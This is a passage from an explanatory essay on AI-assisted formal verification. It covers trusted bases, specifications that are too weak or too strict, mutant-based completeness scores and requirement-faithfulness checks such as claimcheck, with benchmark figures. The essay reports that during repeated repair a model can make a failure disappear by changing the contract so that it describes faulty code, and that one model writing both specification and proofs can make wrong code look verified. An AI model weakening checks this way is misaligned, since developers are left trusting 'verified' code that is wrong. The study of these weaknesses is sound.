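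That argument works only against some errors. If a wrong definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would reject any proof. If the definition let in extra groups, the theorem would still be true and provable, but less informative. Similarly, a successful proof about code is evidence that the specification isn't too strict, but not that it is strict enough.

The code also has to compile, and checking that can require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, in case it did something harmful, but his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, on which the code compiled.

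Lean's comparator tool automates several further checks. It takes a challenge file containing the theorem without its proof, and a solution file containing the claimed proof. It confirms that the solution proves the same theorem and uses only permitted axioms. Its example configuration permits three standard axioms and leaves the second kernel, nanoda, switched off. After July 2026 there is good reason to switch nanoda on, because some of the kernel bugs that Lean's developers have fixed could get past comparator without an external checker.

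Comparator works well for a handoff between models because the expensive model, or preferably a person, writes the challenge file, and the cheap model can't change it. But comparator only protects the statement from changes, so it doesn't catch an error that was in the statement from the start.

### Can people check the base once and reuse it?

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people have come to read too much into the phrase "formally verified". He is optimistic about formal methods, but thinks a proof is harder for an outsider to assess than a failed test. Anyone can check a bug report by trying the input said to cause the failure. A proof is meant to show that no input causes a failure, and a mistake in any definition, model or prover can undermine it.

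Keles also thinks that the phrase "formally verified" used to carry more information. When researchers announced a verified kernel or compiler, their reputations depended on having proved something substantial. seL4 and CompCert went through extensive peer review, other researchers built on them, and people still found bugs. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than those reviewers could handle. He wants people to name the properties they have verified and list what they trusted. By that standard, the Anthropic project should be described as "Claude proved that 239 entry points don't crash under stated conditions" rather than "Claude verified 123 libraries".

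Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs were real, but they don't think such a run can show that the code is correct, because the same model wrote the description of the code, the specification and the proofs.

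A developer can use an unreviewed formalisation to find bugs, but shouldn't skip testing because of one. If Claude misreads the code and reports a bug that isn't there, the developer can discover the mistake by running the code. But if Claude proves its misreading correct, no failure gives anyone a reason to check.

The best reply to these worries is that much of the trusted base doesn't change from job to job. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to build a reusable framework for x86, the kind of processor in most laptops and servers. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have proved the behaviour of one Linux program from start to finish. A model of x86 is harder to write than one of RISC-V, but it covers programs in every language that compiles to x86. Keles agrees that working on compiled programs helps, partly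 for this reason, but he considers the remaining base "still huge" because it includes models of both the processor and Linux.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports that AI agents in a Google DeepMind project proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, as compiled for 64-bit Arm processors. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents found the proofs on their own. The proofs take up about 6.5 million lines and rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules being correct.

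If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, which is only a guess, the trusted lines take 130 hours and the proofs would take 32,500, or about 16 working years. That is a huge saving, though 130 hours is still a lot of reading for a single job. Reuse lowers it further. If reviewing the shared part takes M hours, each job's own specification takes S hours, and n jobs use the same shared part, then

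review time per job = M/n + S.

Suppose reviewing the shared part takes 120 hours and reviewing each specification takes 10. A single job then takes 130 hours of review, but 100 jobs average 11.2 hours each. Beyond 100 jobs, nearly all the review time goes to reading specifications.

A mistake in a shared component affects every proof that depends on it, as the bug in Lean's runtime did. But a widely used component also has more people looking for its mistakes, and one fix helps everyone who uses it. On balance, the reply seems right for kernels, processor models and mechanical translators.

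It works less well for specifications, because most jobs need their own. Anthropic and Theorem could use almost the same specification 239 times only because almost everyone wants programs not to crash.

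## Specifications that are too weak

Anthropic's 239 theorems don't cover the output at all, and a gap that large is easy to see. Gaps can be much harder to see in a specification that does describe the output.

### Counting the functions that pass

For very short lists, we can count how many wrong sorting functions a specification accepts. Suppose every list contains exactly three bits. There are eight such lists, and a function can return any of them for each input, so there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible functions. Only one sorts every list correctly.

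The table starts with the loosest specification and adds one condition per row.

| Condition added | Outputs allowed | Functions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Same length as the input | 8 for every input | 8⁸ = 16,777,216 |
| Non-decreasing order | 4 for every input | 4⁸ = 65,536 |
| Same set of values as the input | 1 for 000 and 111, 2 for the other six inputs | 2⁶ = 64 |
| Same number of each value | 1 for every input | 1 |

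When a function sorts a list of three bits, the only possible correct outputs are 000, 001, 011 and 111. If the specification covers only length and order, a function that always returns 000 passes. Requiring the output to contain the same set of values as the input rules that function out, but still allows either 001 or 011 for any input that contains both 0 and 1. Six of the eight possible inputs contain both, so 64 functions pass, and 63 of them sort at least one list incorrectly.

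One of the 63 functions is an easy mistake to make. It removes duplicates, sorts what is left and repeats the last item until the list is back to its original length, so it turns 001 into 011. A verifier would prove that this function meets the specification.

The gap grows quickly with the length of the list. There are 1,022 ten-bit lists that contain both values, and each has nine allowed outputs under the same three conditions, so the number of functions that pass has 976 digits. A cheap model that is told to sort a list will usually sort it, but when it makes a mistake, the check catches the mistake only if the specification rules it out.

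Example tests can rule out some of the wrong functions that a weak specification allows. With three-bit lists, each test on a list that contains both 0 and 1 halves the number of functions that pass, so six tests would leave only the right one. With ten-bit lists, it would take 1,022 tests.

### Proving that a specification is strong or weak

Nobody can count the functions on lists of every length, but a verifier can sometimes prove that a specification allows only one output per input. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, built a tool that does this for Dafny. They write A(x) for the set of outputs that the postcondition accepts for the input x, and call a specification

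- strong if the precondition permits at least one input, and A(x) has exactly one member for every permitted input;
- weak if A(x) has more than one member for some permitted input;
- vacuous if the precondition permits no input;
- infeasible if A(x) is empty for some permitted input, so that no program can meet the specification.

To show that a specification is strong, the tool writes a small program that calls the function twice on the same input, and the verifier tries to prove that the two results are equal. A verifier reasons about a call using only the function's contract, so the proof can't rely on what the code does. With precondition P and postcondition Q, it has to establish that

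for all x, y₁ and y₂: if P(x), Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂), then y₁ = y₂.

The contract used earlier for the larger of two integers fails this test. Its postcondition, r ≥ x and r ≥ y, allows both 1 and 2 as results when x = 0 and y = 1. Adding the condition that r = x or r = y makes the specification strong. Any two acceptable results, r₁ and r₂, are then each equal to x or y, and each is at least as large as both x and y, so r₁ ≥ r₂ and r₂ ≥ r₁, which means they are equal.

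If the proof fails, the specification may still be strong, because the verifier may only need a hint. The tool therefore looks for a second implementation that also verifies but gives a different output for some permitted input, which is direct evidence that the specification is weak. It makes small changes to the original code, keeps the versions that still verify, and runs them alongside the original on generated inputs.

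One function in the researchers' data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. For a ladder with one rung at a height of 463 and a maximum step of 1, the function returns 462. But its postcondition only requires the result to be at least zero, so a version that always returns 0 also verifies.

That function comes from *VeriEquivBench*, which had labelled its specification strong. Silva and colleagues tested 3,910 functions from this benchmark and an older one, Dafny-Synthesis, and found 587 strong specifications and 3,323 weak ones. Their tool settled 91.3% of the cases automatically. Of the remaining 340, the researchers wrote evidence for four by hand, and an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 produced evidence for the other 336 for about $90. Dafny and a small validator can recheck all the evidence.

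The high share of weak specifications is little evidence about specifications in general, because many of those in *VeriEquivBench* are deliberately incomplete versions written by a model. The wrong labels are more informative. Among the *VeriEquivBench* files that contain a single function, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. In Dafny-Synthesis, which people labelled by hand, about 10% of the specifications labelled strong were weak, so a careful reader can evidently miss this kind of gap.

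The strength proof builds on an earlier one by Zeng, Che and colleagues (*VeriEquivBench*, 2025). They applied theirs to existing benchmarks, where it succeeded for 76% of the examples in Dafny-Synthesis, 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench. The true shares of strong specifications may be higher, since the proof can fail for a strong one. In Silva and colleagues' comparison, the earlier proof succeeded for 453 of the 587 strong specifications and the new one for 515.

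Weak specifications also occur in systems that experts built carefully. The specification of IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny, didn't require each request to take effect exactly once, although the code ensured it. Silva and colleagues report that Fonseca's team wrote a small patch that turned off the detection of duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification.

In a handoff, the author can attempt the strength proof before anyone writes the code, because the proof needs only the contract. If the proof fails, the developer can have two cheap models implement the specification independently. If both versions verify but give different results on some permitted input, the specification is weak, and the person who asked for the work still has to decide what the code should do on that input. Agreement would not prove the specification strong enough, since both models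 may have made the same natural choice.

### When several answers are right

A weak specification isn't always bad. Suppose someone wants a shortest route from A to D, and the options are 4 km through B, 4 km through C and 5 km through E. Either 4 km route would do, so the specification can allow both.

| Specification | Routes accepted | Strong or weak | Matches the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
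| Any route from A to D | B, C, E | Weak | No, it accepts a longer route |
| Any shortest route | B, C | Weak | Yes |
| The shortest route that comes first alphabetically | B | Strong | No, it rejects a good route |
| The longest route that comes first alphabetically | E | Strong | No |

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines a requirement as a relation that gives a set of correct outputs for each valid input. A specification is faithful if it accepts exactly those inputs and outputs. Under this definition, the second specification in the table is faithful but weak. Adding the alphabetical rule would make it strong, but the checker would then reject correct code that returns the route through C.

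The author can still use the strength proof by comparing accepted outputs only on the properties that matter. Here, the verifier would have to prove that any two accepted routes have the same length. The specification "any shortest route" passes this test, but "any route" fails.

The last row of the table shows that a strong specification can describe the wrong function. "Return the list in descending order with the same items" is also strong, but wrong for somebody who wants ascending order. Silva and colleagues found one real example in Dafny-Synthesis, where the specification fixed every output but didn't match the task description. They also compared ten strong specifications from *VeriEquivBench* with their descriptions, and all ten matched. A proof of strength could not have established these matches, because it doesn't involve the description.

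### Scores based on mutants

A program with a small deliberate change, such as the ladder function that always returns 0, is called a mutant. Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, used mutants to score how completely a specification describes a program:

completeness score = mutants that fail verification / all mutants.

A mutated program that still verifies can reveal a gap in its specification. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns the items two arrays have in common. Its postcondition requires every returned item to be in both arrays, but doesn't require the function to return every shared item. If the lines that add items to the result are deleted, the function always returns an empty list, and Dafny still verifies it. The researchers examined by hand 284 mutants of published Dafny programs that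 still verified, and found five weak specifications.

Many surviving mutants are harmless because they behave exactly like the original. For example, in the function that returns the larger of x and y, replacing `x ≥ y` with `x > y` makes no difference, since both branches return the same number when x and y are equal. Even an exact specification can therefore score less than 1.

The score also depends on who or what made the mutants. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) reports that Claude-4.5's completeness score was 0.21 with all the mutants and 0.29 without those written by language models.

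It is also hard to choose a passing score. In a small comparison by Le-Cong and colleagues, eight specifications that people judged complete averaged 0.91, and twelve judged incomplete averaged 0.77, with a wide spread. The score also covers only specifications that verify. CodeLlama-34B scored 100% for completeness, but only 0.1% of its specifications verified, or about one program out of 700.

A related method checks which parts of the code the proof depends on. Tomb and Joshi count code as uncovered if the program would still verify no matter what replaced it. This exposes code that the specification doesn't constrain at all, but it can't find every gap. For example, the proof that the larger-of-two function satisfies r ≥ x and r ≥ y depends on both branches, so both count as covered even though the postcondition is weak.

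### What a single score leaves out

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, argue that a completeness score is little help to a model that has to repair a specification. Their example is a Java function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote a specification for it with two faults:

- The precondition permits only characters from A to z, so it excludes valid inputs such as +.
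- The postcondition requires a lowercase letter to become a capital, but not the same letter, so b could become Q. It allows any output for a capital letter.

The first fault needs a looser condition, and the second needs a tighter one. The OpenJML verifier accepted the specification despite both faults. The researchers then used 33 mutants to calculate completeness scores for this specification and three others.

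| Specification | Mutants that fail verification | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 0.09 |
| The model's, with both faults | 12 | 0.36 |
| The model's, without the precondition | 13 | 0.39 |
| Exact output for every case | 31 | 0.94 |

The scores rank the specifications correctly, but a score of 0.36 doesn't show what to fix. Removing the precondition corrects one of the two faults but raises the score by just one mutant, which fails only because OpenJML can't prove a range check in the changed code. The exact specification stays at 0.94 because the last two mutants behave like the original, so a model that kept revising until it reached 1 would never finish.

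Misu and colleagues replace the single score with four:

| Test | What a low score means |
|---|---|
| Does the postcondition accept correct outputs? | The postcondition is wrong |
| Does the postcondition reject altered outputs? | The postcondition is too loose |
| Does the precondition accept valid inputs? | The precondition is too strict |
| Does the precondition reject inputs that make the function fail? | The precondition is too loose |

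For each function, they ran the original code to collect five inputs with their correct outputs, and altered each output in up to five ways. They then replaced the function's body with these fixed values and had OpenJML try to prove that the specification accepted or rejected them. If OpenJML could prove neither, the case didn't count. In the letter example, the input "+" would lower the third score, and the output "C" for the input "b" would lower the second.

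They applied these tests to 14,934 specifications that had passed the verifier. About 23% had no postcondition at all, and only 36% scored at least 0.75 on both postcondition tests. Two older tools and six language models, including GPT-4o, wrote these specifications, so current models would probably do better.

The four scores are rough. They matched human judgements of adequacy for only 67 of 100 specifications. On the 55 of these that had a mutant score, the mutant score agreed better with people's ratings of completeness than the four scores did. Mutants seem more useful for ranking specifications, and the four scores for repairing them.

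Coding agents were also shown the scores while writing specifications, then evaluated on final tests they hadn't seen. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of tasks for which OpenAI's Codex produced a verified specification that passed both postcondition tests rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on another. Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%.

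However, the share of Claude Code's specifications that verified fell from 86% to 74% on the first benchmark and from 68% to 45% on the second, because a tighter postcondition is harder to prove. In a handoff, this would lower the pass rate p and raise the expected cost.

This method is also harder to use in handoffs because it gets its correct outputs by running existing code. When an expensive model writes the specification first, there is no code to run, so somebody has to supply examples of right and wrong outputs. The examples of wrong outputs are worth including. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compared specifications for 110 programs with ones that people had written, and found four with a precondition that was too loose or a postcondition that was too strict. When the researchers added tests that were supposed to fail,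 Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four.

### What "99% verified" can mean

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single verification rate mixes up three questions, which they call surfaces:

- **Surface A:** Does the verifier accept the program?
- **Surface B:** Does the program's postcondition refer to the specification?
- **Surface C:** Does the specification match the requirement?

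The test for surface B applies to systems that keep the specification and the implementation in separate files. A program passes if at least one of its postconditions names a condition or function defined in the specification file. The test takes less than ten milliseconds because it only checks for names.

One study compared A and B by reproducing another team's method, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each of the 164 HumanEval problems. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1%), but only 1.9% of the accepted programs passed the test for surface B.

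The 1.9% is the share of programs whose postcondition uses a name from the specification file, which is different from the share with a meaningful specification. It would exclude a postcondition such as r = 2 × x if the model wrote it out directly, even though that postcondition fixes the output, and it would include a named condition that is always true.

In the same experiment, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all, which is better evidence of weak specifications. Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but nothing about whether the answers were right. The model was following the example in its prompt, which also had no postcondition and compared results with expected values only when the program ran. Most of the code worked, and 92.6% of the programs passed HumanEval's basic tests, but the 99.1% verification rate wasn't evidence of that.

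The researchers studied the difference between B and C using their own system, which rejects any component that fails the test for surface B. They counted a Rust program as fully verified only if every component passed. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs failed hidden tests, and on the VeriContest problems, 229 of 1,545 did. These failures could have come from a wrong or weak specification, an error in the translation from Dafny, or faulty tests.

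On the VeriContest problems, 1,316 programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them also passed the benchmark's checks of their preconditions and postconditions. Most of the working programs therefore had a specification with a detectable fault. All the experiments used Opus 4.7, so other models may do better or worse.

### Preconditions that exclude real inputs

A contract guarantees something only for inputs that meet its precondition. Suppose a specification for sorting three-bit lists keeps the exact sorting postcondition but adds the precondition that the list is already in order. Four of the eight lists meet it. The function may return any of the eight lists for each of the other four, so 8⁴ = 4,096 functions pass, including one that returns every list unchanged. The specification still counts as strong because each permitted input has exactly one acceptable output.

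Now suppose the precondition is that no two items are equal, which sounds reasonable for a sorting function. A list of three bits always contains a repeat, so no input meets the precondition and all 16,777,216 functions pass.

Models sometimes write preconditions that are slightly too strict. *VERINA* (2025) describes a task in which k could be any number up to the count of distinct items in a list. The model wrote k < count, when it should have allowed k to equal the count. Agarwal and colleagues give a similar example, a binary search whose precondition requires each item to be larger than the one before. This precondition excludes the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, so a proof would not cover how the program handles repeated items.

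Houdini, one of the older automatic tools in Misu and colleagues' study, starts with a large set of possible conditions and removes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier assumes preconditions rather than checking them, so Houdini keeps preconditions that contradict each other. It had the highest verification rate in the study, 94% on one benchmark. But in about 91% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input.

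A verifier can detect some empty preconditions. Silva and colleagues add the statement `assert false` to the end of each strength proof. If Dafny can prove the assertion, the assumptions contradict one another, and the validator rejects the proof. Dafny may fail to find a contradiction, and the check doesn't detect a precondition that permits only one list in a million.

A developer can find out whether a precondition is too strict by evaluating it on past inputs. If 40% of last month's lists contained repeated items and the precondition forbids them, the proof doesn't cover those lists. This check matters most where data comes from users or unverified programs. Inside a verified program, the verifier checks the precondition at every call, so one that is too strict usually makes the caller's proof fail.

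### When a partial specification is enough

A specification can leave out a lot and still be useful if nobody relies on what it omits. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that is meant to shrink a box by 2 units. The old version reduces only the width, and the new version also reduces the height. Another function, `usable_width`, calls it and reads only the width. The question is whether the correction changes anything for that caller.

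A contract that describes the old version's whole output would also specify the height, so a comparison with the new version would show the correction as a difference. The partial contract requires only that the new width equal the old width minus 2. The verifier proves that the old version meets this contract, then proves that the new version gives the same width as any output the contract allows. Both proofs succeed, so `usable_width` is unaffected.

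If the contract left the width open too, it would allow widths that the new version never produces, and the comparison would fail. The developer would get a false alarm, but the verifier wouldn't approve a harmful change. The same omission is more dangerous in a handoff, because the checker compares the cheap model's code directly with the contract, so code that returns the wrong width passes.

The exception is when a verifier also checks the code that calls the function. A proof about `usable_width` can use only what the contract for the shrinking function guarantees. If the contract doesn't mention the width, the verifier can't prove that `usable_width` returns the right number, and the failure exposes the gap. Partial contracts are therefore fairly safe inside a verified program, as long as the specification of the whole program covers what its users need.

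Contracts that are just sufficient for their callers may also lose little precision. Charalambous and colleagues had three models write such contracts and then try to tighten them. The original and tightened versions were equivalent for 18 of the 20 functions where the researchers could compare them with one model, 13 of 15 with another and 14 of 18 with the third. The programs averaged about 20 lines, so contracts for larger functions may leave more room for tightening.

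At the outer edge of a system, a partial specification is still useful if it rules out a failure that matters. The theorems about the 239 entry points are extremely weak, since almost any output satisfies them, but they rule out a class of crashes and memory errors. A developer can combine such a proof with ordinary tests of the output. In the sorting job, a developer who can prove only that the result is in order and has the right length should keep that proof and also test whether any items have changed.

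## Specifications that state the wrong requirement

A specification can fix every output and still describe a different job. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of `remove_front`, a function that should remove the front element of an array and return the rest. Its Dafny contract has two lines:

`requires a.Length > 0`

`ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

Here `a` is the input and `c` is the result. The slice `a[0..n]` stops just before position n, so the postcondition requires `c` to be `a` without its last element. For the array 1, 2, 3, it requires 1, 2, but the person wanted 2, 3. The contract counts as strong because it allows exactly one output for each non-empty array. A verifier would accept code that removes the last element and reject code that removes the first.

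### Why a verifier can't test faithfulness

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues write faithfulness as an equation between two sets of input and output pairs, R for those that the requirement allows and S for those that the specification allows:

S = R.

The `remove_front` contract violates this equation in both directions, because it allows wrong outputs and forbids the right ones. S and R agree only on arrays whose elements are all equal, such as 7, 7, 7, because those are the only arrays where removing the first element gives the same result as removing the last.

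A verifier can't test whether S = R, because it receives only the code and the specification. Suppose a second person wants a function that removes the last element, and the expensive model writes the same contract for both people. The verifier returns the same result both times, although the contract matches only one person's requirement. Writing R in a formal language for the verifier to compare with S would produce another specification, which could contain the same mistake.

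### How well models write specifications

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing Rocq specifications for the 164 HumanEval tasks. The models received each task's English description and a working program. A specification passed if a prover could prove that it accepted all of the task's correct examples (about 756 on average) and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed on 28.05% of the tasks, GPT-5 on 15.24%, Claude Opus 4.5 on 14.63% and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 1.22%.

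These scores are probably far too low. The prover, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, could prove all the correct examples for only 30.49% of the human experts' specifications. Gemini's own specifications scored almost as well as the experts'. Many of the other failures were syntax errors, since only 7.93% of DeepSeek's specifications compiled. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, tested newer models on a task closer to a real job. A model read a requirement in English, wrote a formal specification and then wrote code to meet it. A verifier checked the code against that specification. The researchers also prepared a hidden list of conditions for each of the 400 problems, and a program tested whether the model's specification covered all of them.

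| Model | Code verified | Code verified and specification covered the list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 63.5% | 35.5% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 80.5% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 59.8% |

On average, 71.0% of the code verified, but only about 44% also had a specification that covered the list. The more capable models did better, but 29% of Claude Sonnet 5's verified programs still met an incomplete specification, compared with 47% of DeepSeek V3.2's. The test doesn't penalise extra conditions, so some of the specifications that covered the list may have been too strict.

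The gap was widest in C, where a specification also has to describe which memory a function may read and change. Claude Sonnet 5 verified 73 of the 100 C programs, but only 30 of those had a complete specification, compared with 76 of its 79 verified Python programs.

Repairing the code doesn't help when the specification is wrong. For DeepSeek V3.2 in C, rounds of repair raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number with a complete specification only rose from 8 to 11. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would think the system had become nearly twice as good. When Kimi had to list the constraints before formalising them, its Rust specifications covered more of the requirements, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60.

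The form of the specification matters most for cheap models. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026), Dubray had seven models specify the payment system of a working restaurant from its source code, in three forms:

- **A short function.** It takes the current state and an action, and returns the next state for every combination of the two.
- **TLA+.** The model writes the same transitions in a restricted form of this language.
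- **SAM.** This is a programming pattern that Dubray designed, in which several components have to work together through a library.

Each score is the average percentage of 101 recorded steps that the specification reproduced, over five attempts.

| Model | Short function | TLA+ | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 98.8 |
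| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.8 | 79.6 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 97.0 | 34.5 | 79.6 |
| Devstral | 92.7 | 65.7 | 58.2 |
| Leanstral | 87.7 | 47.5 | 64.6 |

The short function was the best form, or tied for best, with every model. Haiku 4.5 scored zero with SAM because all five of its attempts copied the way the restaurant's code registers actions, which the library in the test didn't accept. None of the actions ran, although most of the logic was right. TLA+ scores were lower partly because the scoring couldn't handle a common TLA+ way of writing steps where nothing changes. Haiku reached 97.1% in TLA+ on the steps that the test could score.

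A developer who wants a state machine from a cheap model should therefore probably ask for one short function. But Dubray's scores measure agreement with existing code, so a specification that scores 100% reproduces any bug in that code.

### Specifications that follow faulty code

Wang and colleagues tested whether models would copy such bugs. They collected 903 faulty C programs submitted to programming contests and gave three models each program and its requirement, without saying that the code was faulty. The models had to write a contract in ACSL, a notation for specifying C programs. The verifier Frama-C then checked the code against the contract, and the code should fail this check if the contract is faithful to the requirement.

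The researchers also turned the contracts into runtime checks and ran them on up to 40 test cases each, to find out why code had passed or failed. The table gives the number of programs in each category.

| Category | What happened | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The code failed, and the contract matched the requirement | 222 | 219 | 235 |
| Wrong | The code failed, but the contract didn't match the requirement | 103 | 109 | 156 |
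| Misled | The code passed because the contract described the faulty behaviour | 48 | 36 | 27 |
| Weak | The code passed because the contract allowed too much | 35 | 33 | 6 |
| Other | The researchers couldn't classify the contract | 82 | 116 | 303 |
| Invalid | Frama-C rejected the contract's syntax | 413 | 390 | 176 |

Each of the three models wrote a correct contract for only about a quarter of the programs. GPT-5.5's true count may be higher, because the runtime checks often couldn't handle its complex contracts. The categories are also approximate, since they agreed only moderately with those that people assigned to a sample of 150 contracts.

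The misled and weak contracts are the dangerous ones, because they let faulty code through. The two kinds together accounted for 9.2% of the programs for GPT-5.4-mini, 7.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 3.7% for GPT-5.5. Misled contracts outnumbered weak ones for every model.

Those rates look low, but correct programs didn't pass often either. On 500 correct programs, the models' contracts verified 14.6%, 15.6% and 25.2% of the time, respectively. If half of the programs a developer checks are faulty, the share of passes that go to faulty code is

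faulty pass rate / (faulty pass rate + correct pass rate).

This comes to 39% for GPT-5.4-mini, 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 13% for GPT-5.5. Using an expensive model makes a large difference here, even though all three wrote similar numbers of correct contracts.

HoarePrompt, an informal method, did better than any of them. It has a model describe the program's state in English, step by step, and then judge whether the code meets the requirement. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones. If half the programs were faulty, about 7% of those it accepted would be faulty. It used more than four times as many tokens as writing a contract. A verified contract is better evidence than a model's judgment only if the contract is faithful to the requirement.

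Repeated repair can also bring a contract closer to describing the buggy behaviour. When Frama-C reports a failure, the model has to determine whether the code or the contract is wrong, and it can always remove the failure by changing the contract. The number of correct contracts from GPT-5.5 was highest after one round of repair and lower after later rounds.

Writing the contract before the code exists, as happens in a handoff, is the obvious remedy, but it made verification harder in Wang and colleagues' tests on correct programs. GPT-5.5's contracts verified 10.4% of the time when it was given only the requirement and the function's signature, 25.2% when it was given the requirement and the code, and 36.6% when it was given only the code. However, a contract inferred from code alone can't reveal that the code does the wrong thing.

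Much of the difficulty came from loop invariants, which a model can hardly write for a loop it hasn't seen. In Qian and colleagues' tests, the model settled the contract first, then added the invariants with the code. This suits a handoff because the implementer can change the invariants without changing what the code must do.

### Why shared authorship makes errors coincide

A specification catches a mistake in the code only if it doesn't contain the same mistake. Suppose the specification's author and its implementer each misread a requirement 10% of the time. If they misread it independently, both get it wrong 1% of the time. If one model does both jobs and always misreads the same sentences in the same way, both get it wrong 10% of the time, and the code passes the check in all of those cases.

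Dubray found a real case in the restaurant's payment system. Claude models had written the code, and the tests used the same project's emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's servers. When the system sends a payment request twice, the server replies with an error that identifies the existing payment. The code read the identifier from the field where the emulator put it, but the payment company's real test server put it somewhere else, so the code for recovering from a repeated request could never have worked. A single request to the real test server revealed the bug, which tests against the emulator could not have done.

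Asking the same model again may not correct an error in the specification. One rule in the payment system covers cases where the card company approves less than the full amount. Mistral Large left this rule out of all five of its short functions, and made the same mistake in TLA+.

The problem is worse in an ordinary handoff, because a cheap model that works from a wrong contract repeats the contract's error, however different it is from the model that wrote the contract. A developer can avoid this by giving another cheap model the requirement without the contract. For `remove_front`, that model would probably write code that removes the first element, and the code would fail verification against the contract. The failure wouldn't show whether the code or the contract was wrong, but it would give the developer a reason to check both.

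### Translating the specification back into English

The tool claimcheck compares the specification with the requirement directly. The simplest way to do this is to show a model both and ask whether they match. However, a model that has just read "remove the front element" expects the contract to do that, and may miss an index that is off by one. Amster and colleagues therefore divide the job between two models:

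1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model, reads the contract and describes in English what it guarantees. It never sees the requirement.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares this description with the requirement. It never sees the contract. It either confirms that they match or names the difference.

For `remove_front`, Haiku wrote that the result contains all elements except the last one. Sonnet then reported that the requirement was to remove the first element.

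Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement. The Dafny pairs are contracts for textbook programs, and the Lean, Isabelle and Rocq pairs are theorem statements for competition mathematics (Isabelle is another proof assistant). Most of the mismatched pairs came from damaging correct ones. The researchers also included 1,029 harmless rewrites that the tool should accept, such as merging two conditions into one with "and", so that a model couldn't score well just by noticing which statements looked edited. All 182 mismatched Dafny contracts pass verification.

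The score averages the share of faithful statements that the tool accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it disputes. Guessing would score about 50. In the table, the "informed" single call also receives the list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches given to claimcheck's judge.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
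| Informed single call | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal statement | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The gain over the informed single call is 4.2 to 6.0 points. Letting Haiku, the first model, see the requirement lowered the share of unfaithful statements that the tool disputed by 6.0 to 8.8 points, as one would expect if Haiku had started to describe what it thought the contract should guarantee.

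Most of the gain comes from fewer false alarms. Compared with the informed single call, claimcheck missed fewer unfaithful statements on Dafny (5.5% compared with 7.7%) but more on Lean (11.6% compared with 4.1%). The Lean result could be a bad trade for a developer, since a false alarm adds some reading while a missed error can put the wrong program into use.

At the Dafny rates, if 100 out of 1,000 contracts were wrong, the tool would dispute about 94 of them and about 75 of the 900 faithful ones. About 0.7% of the contracts it accepted would be wrong, compared with 10% of all the contracts. Real errors may be harder to find than the benchmark's, where 92% of the unfaithful Isabelle statements simply negate the original. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on model-written Lean statements, in which a direct judgement clearly beat the translation method.

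The gain also depends on the judge. The researchers tried other judges, but only in the version where the judge also sees the formal statement. These are the results for Lean:

| Judge | Informed single call | claimcheck, judge also sees the formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 55.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.8 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
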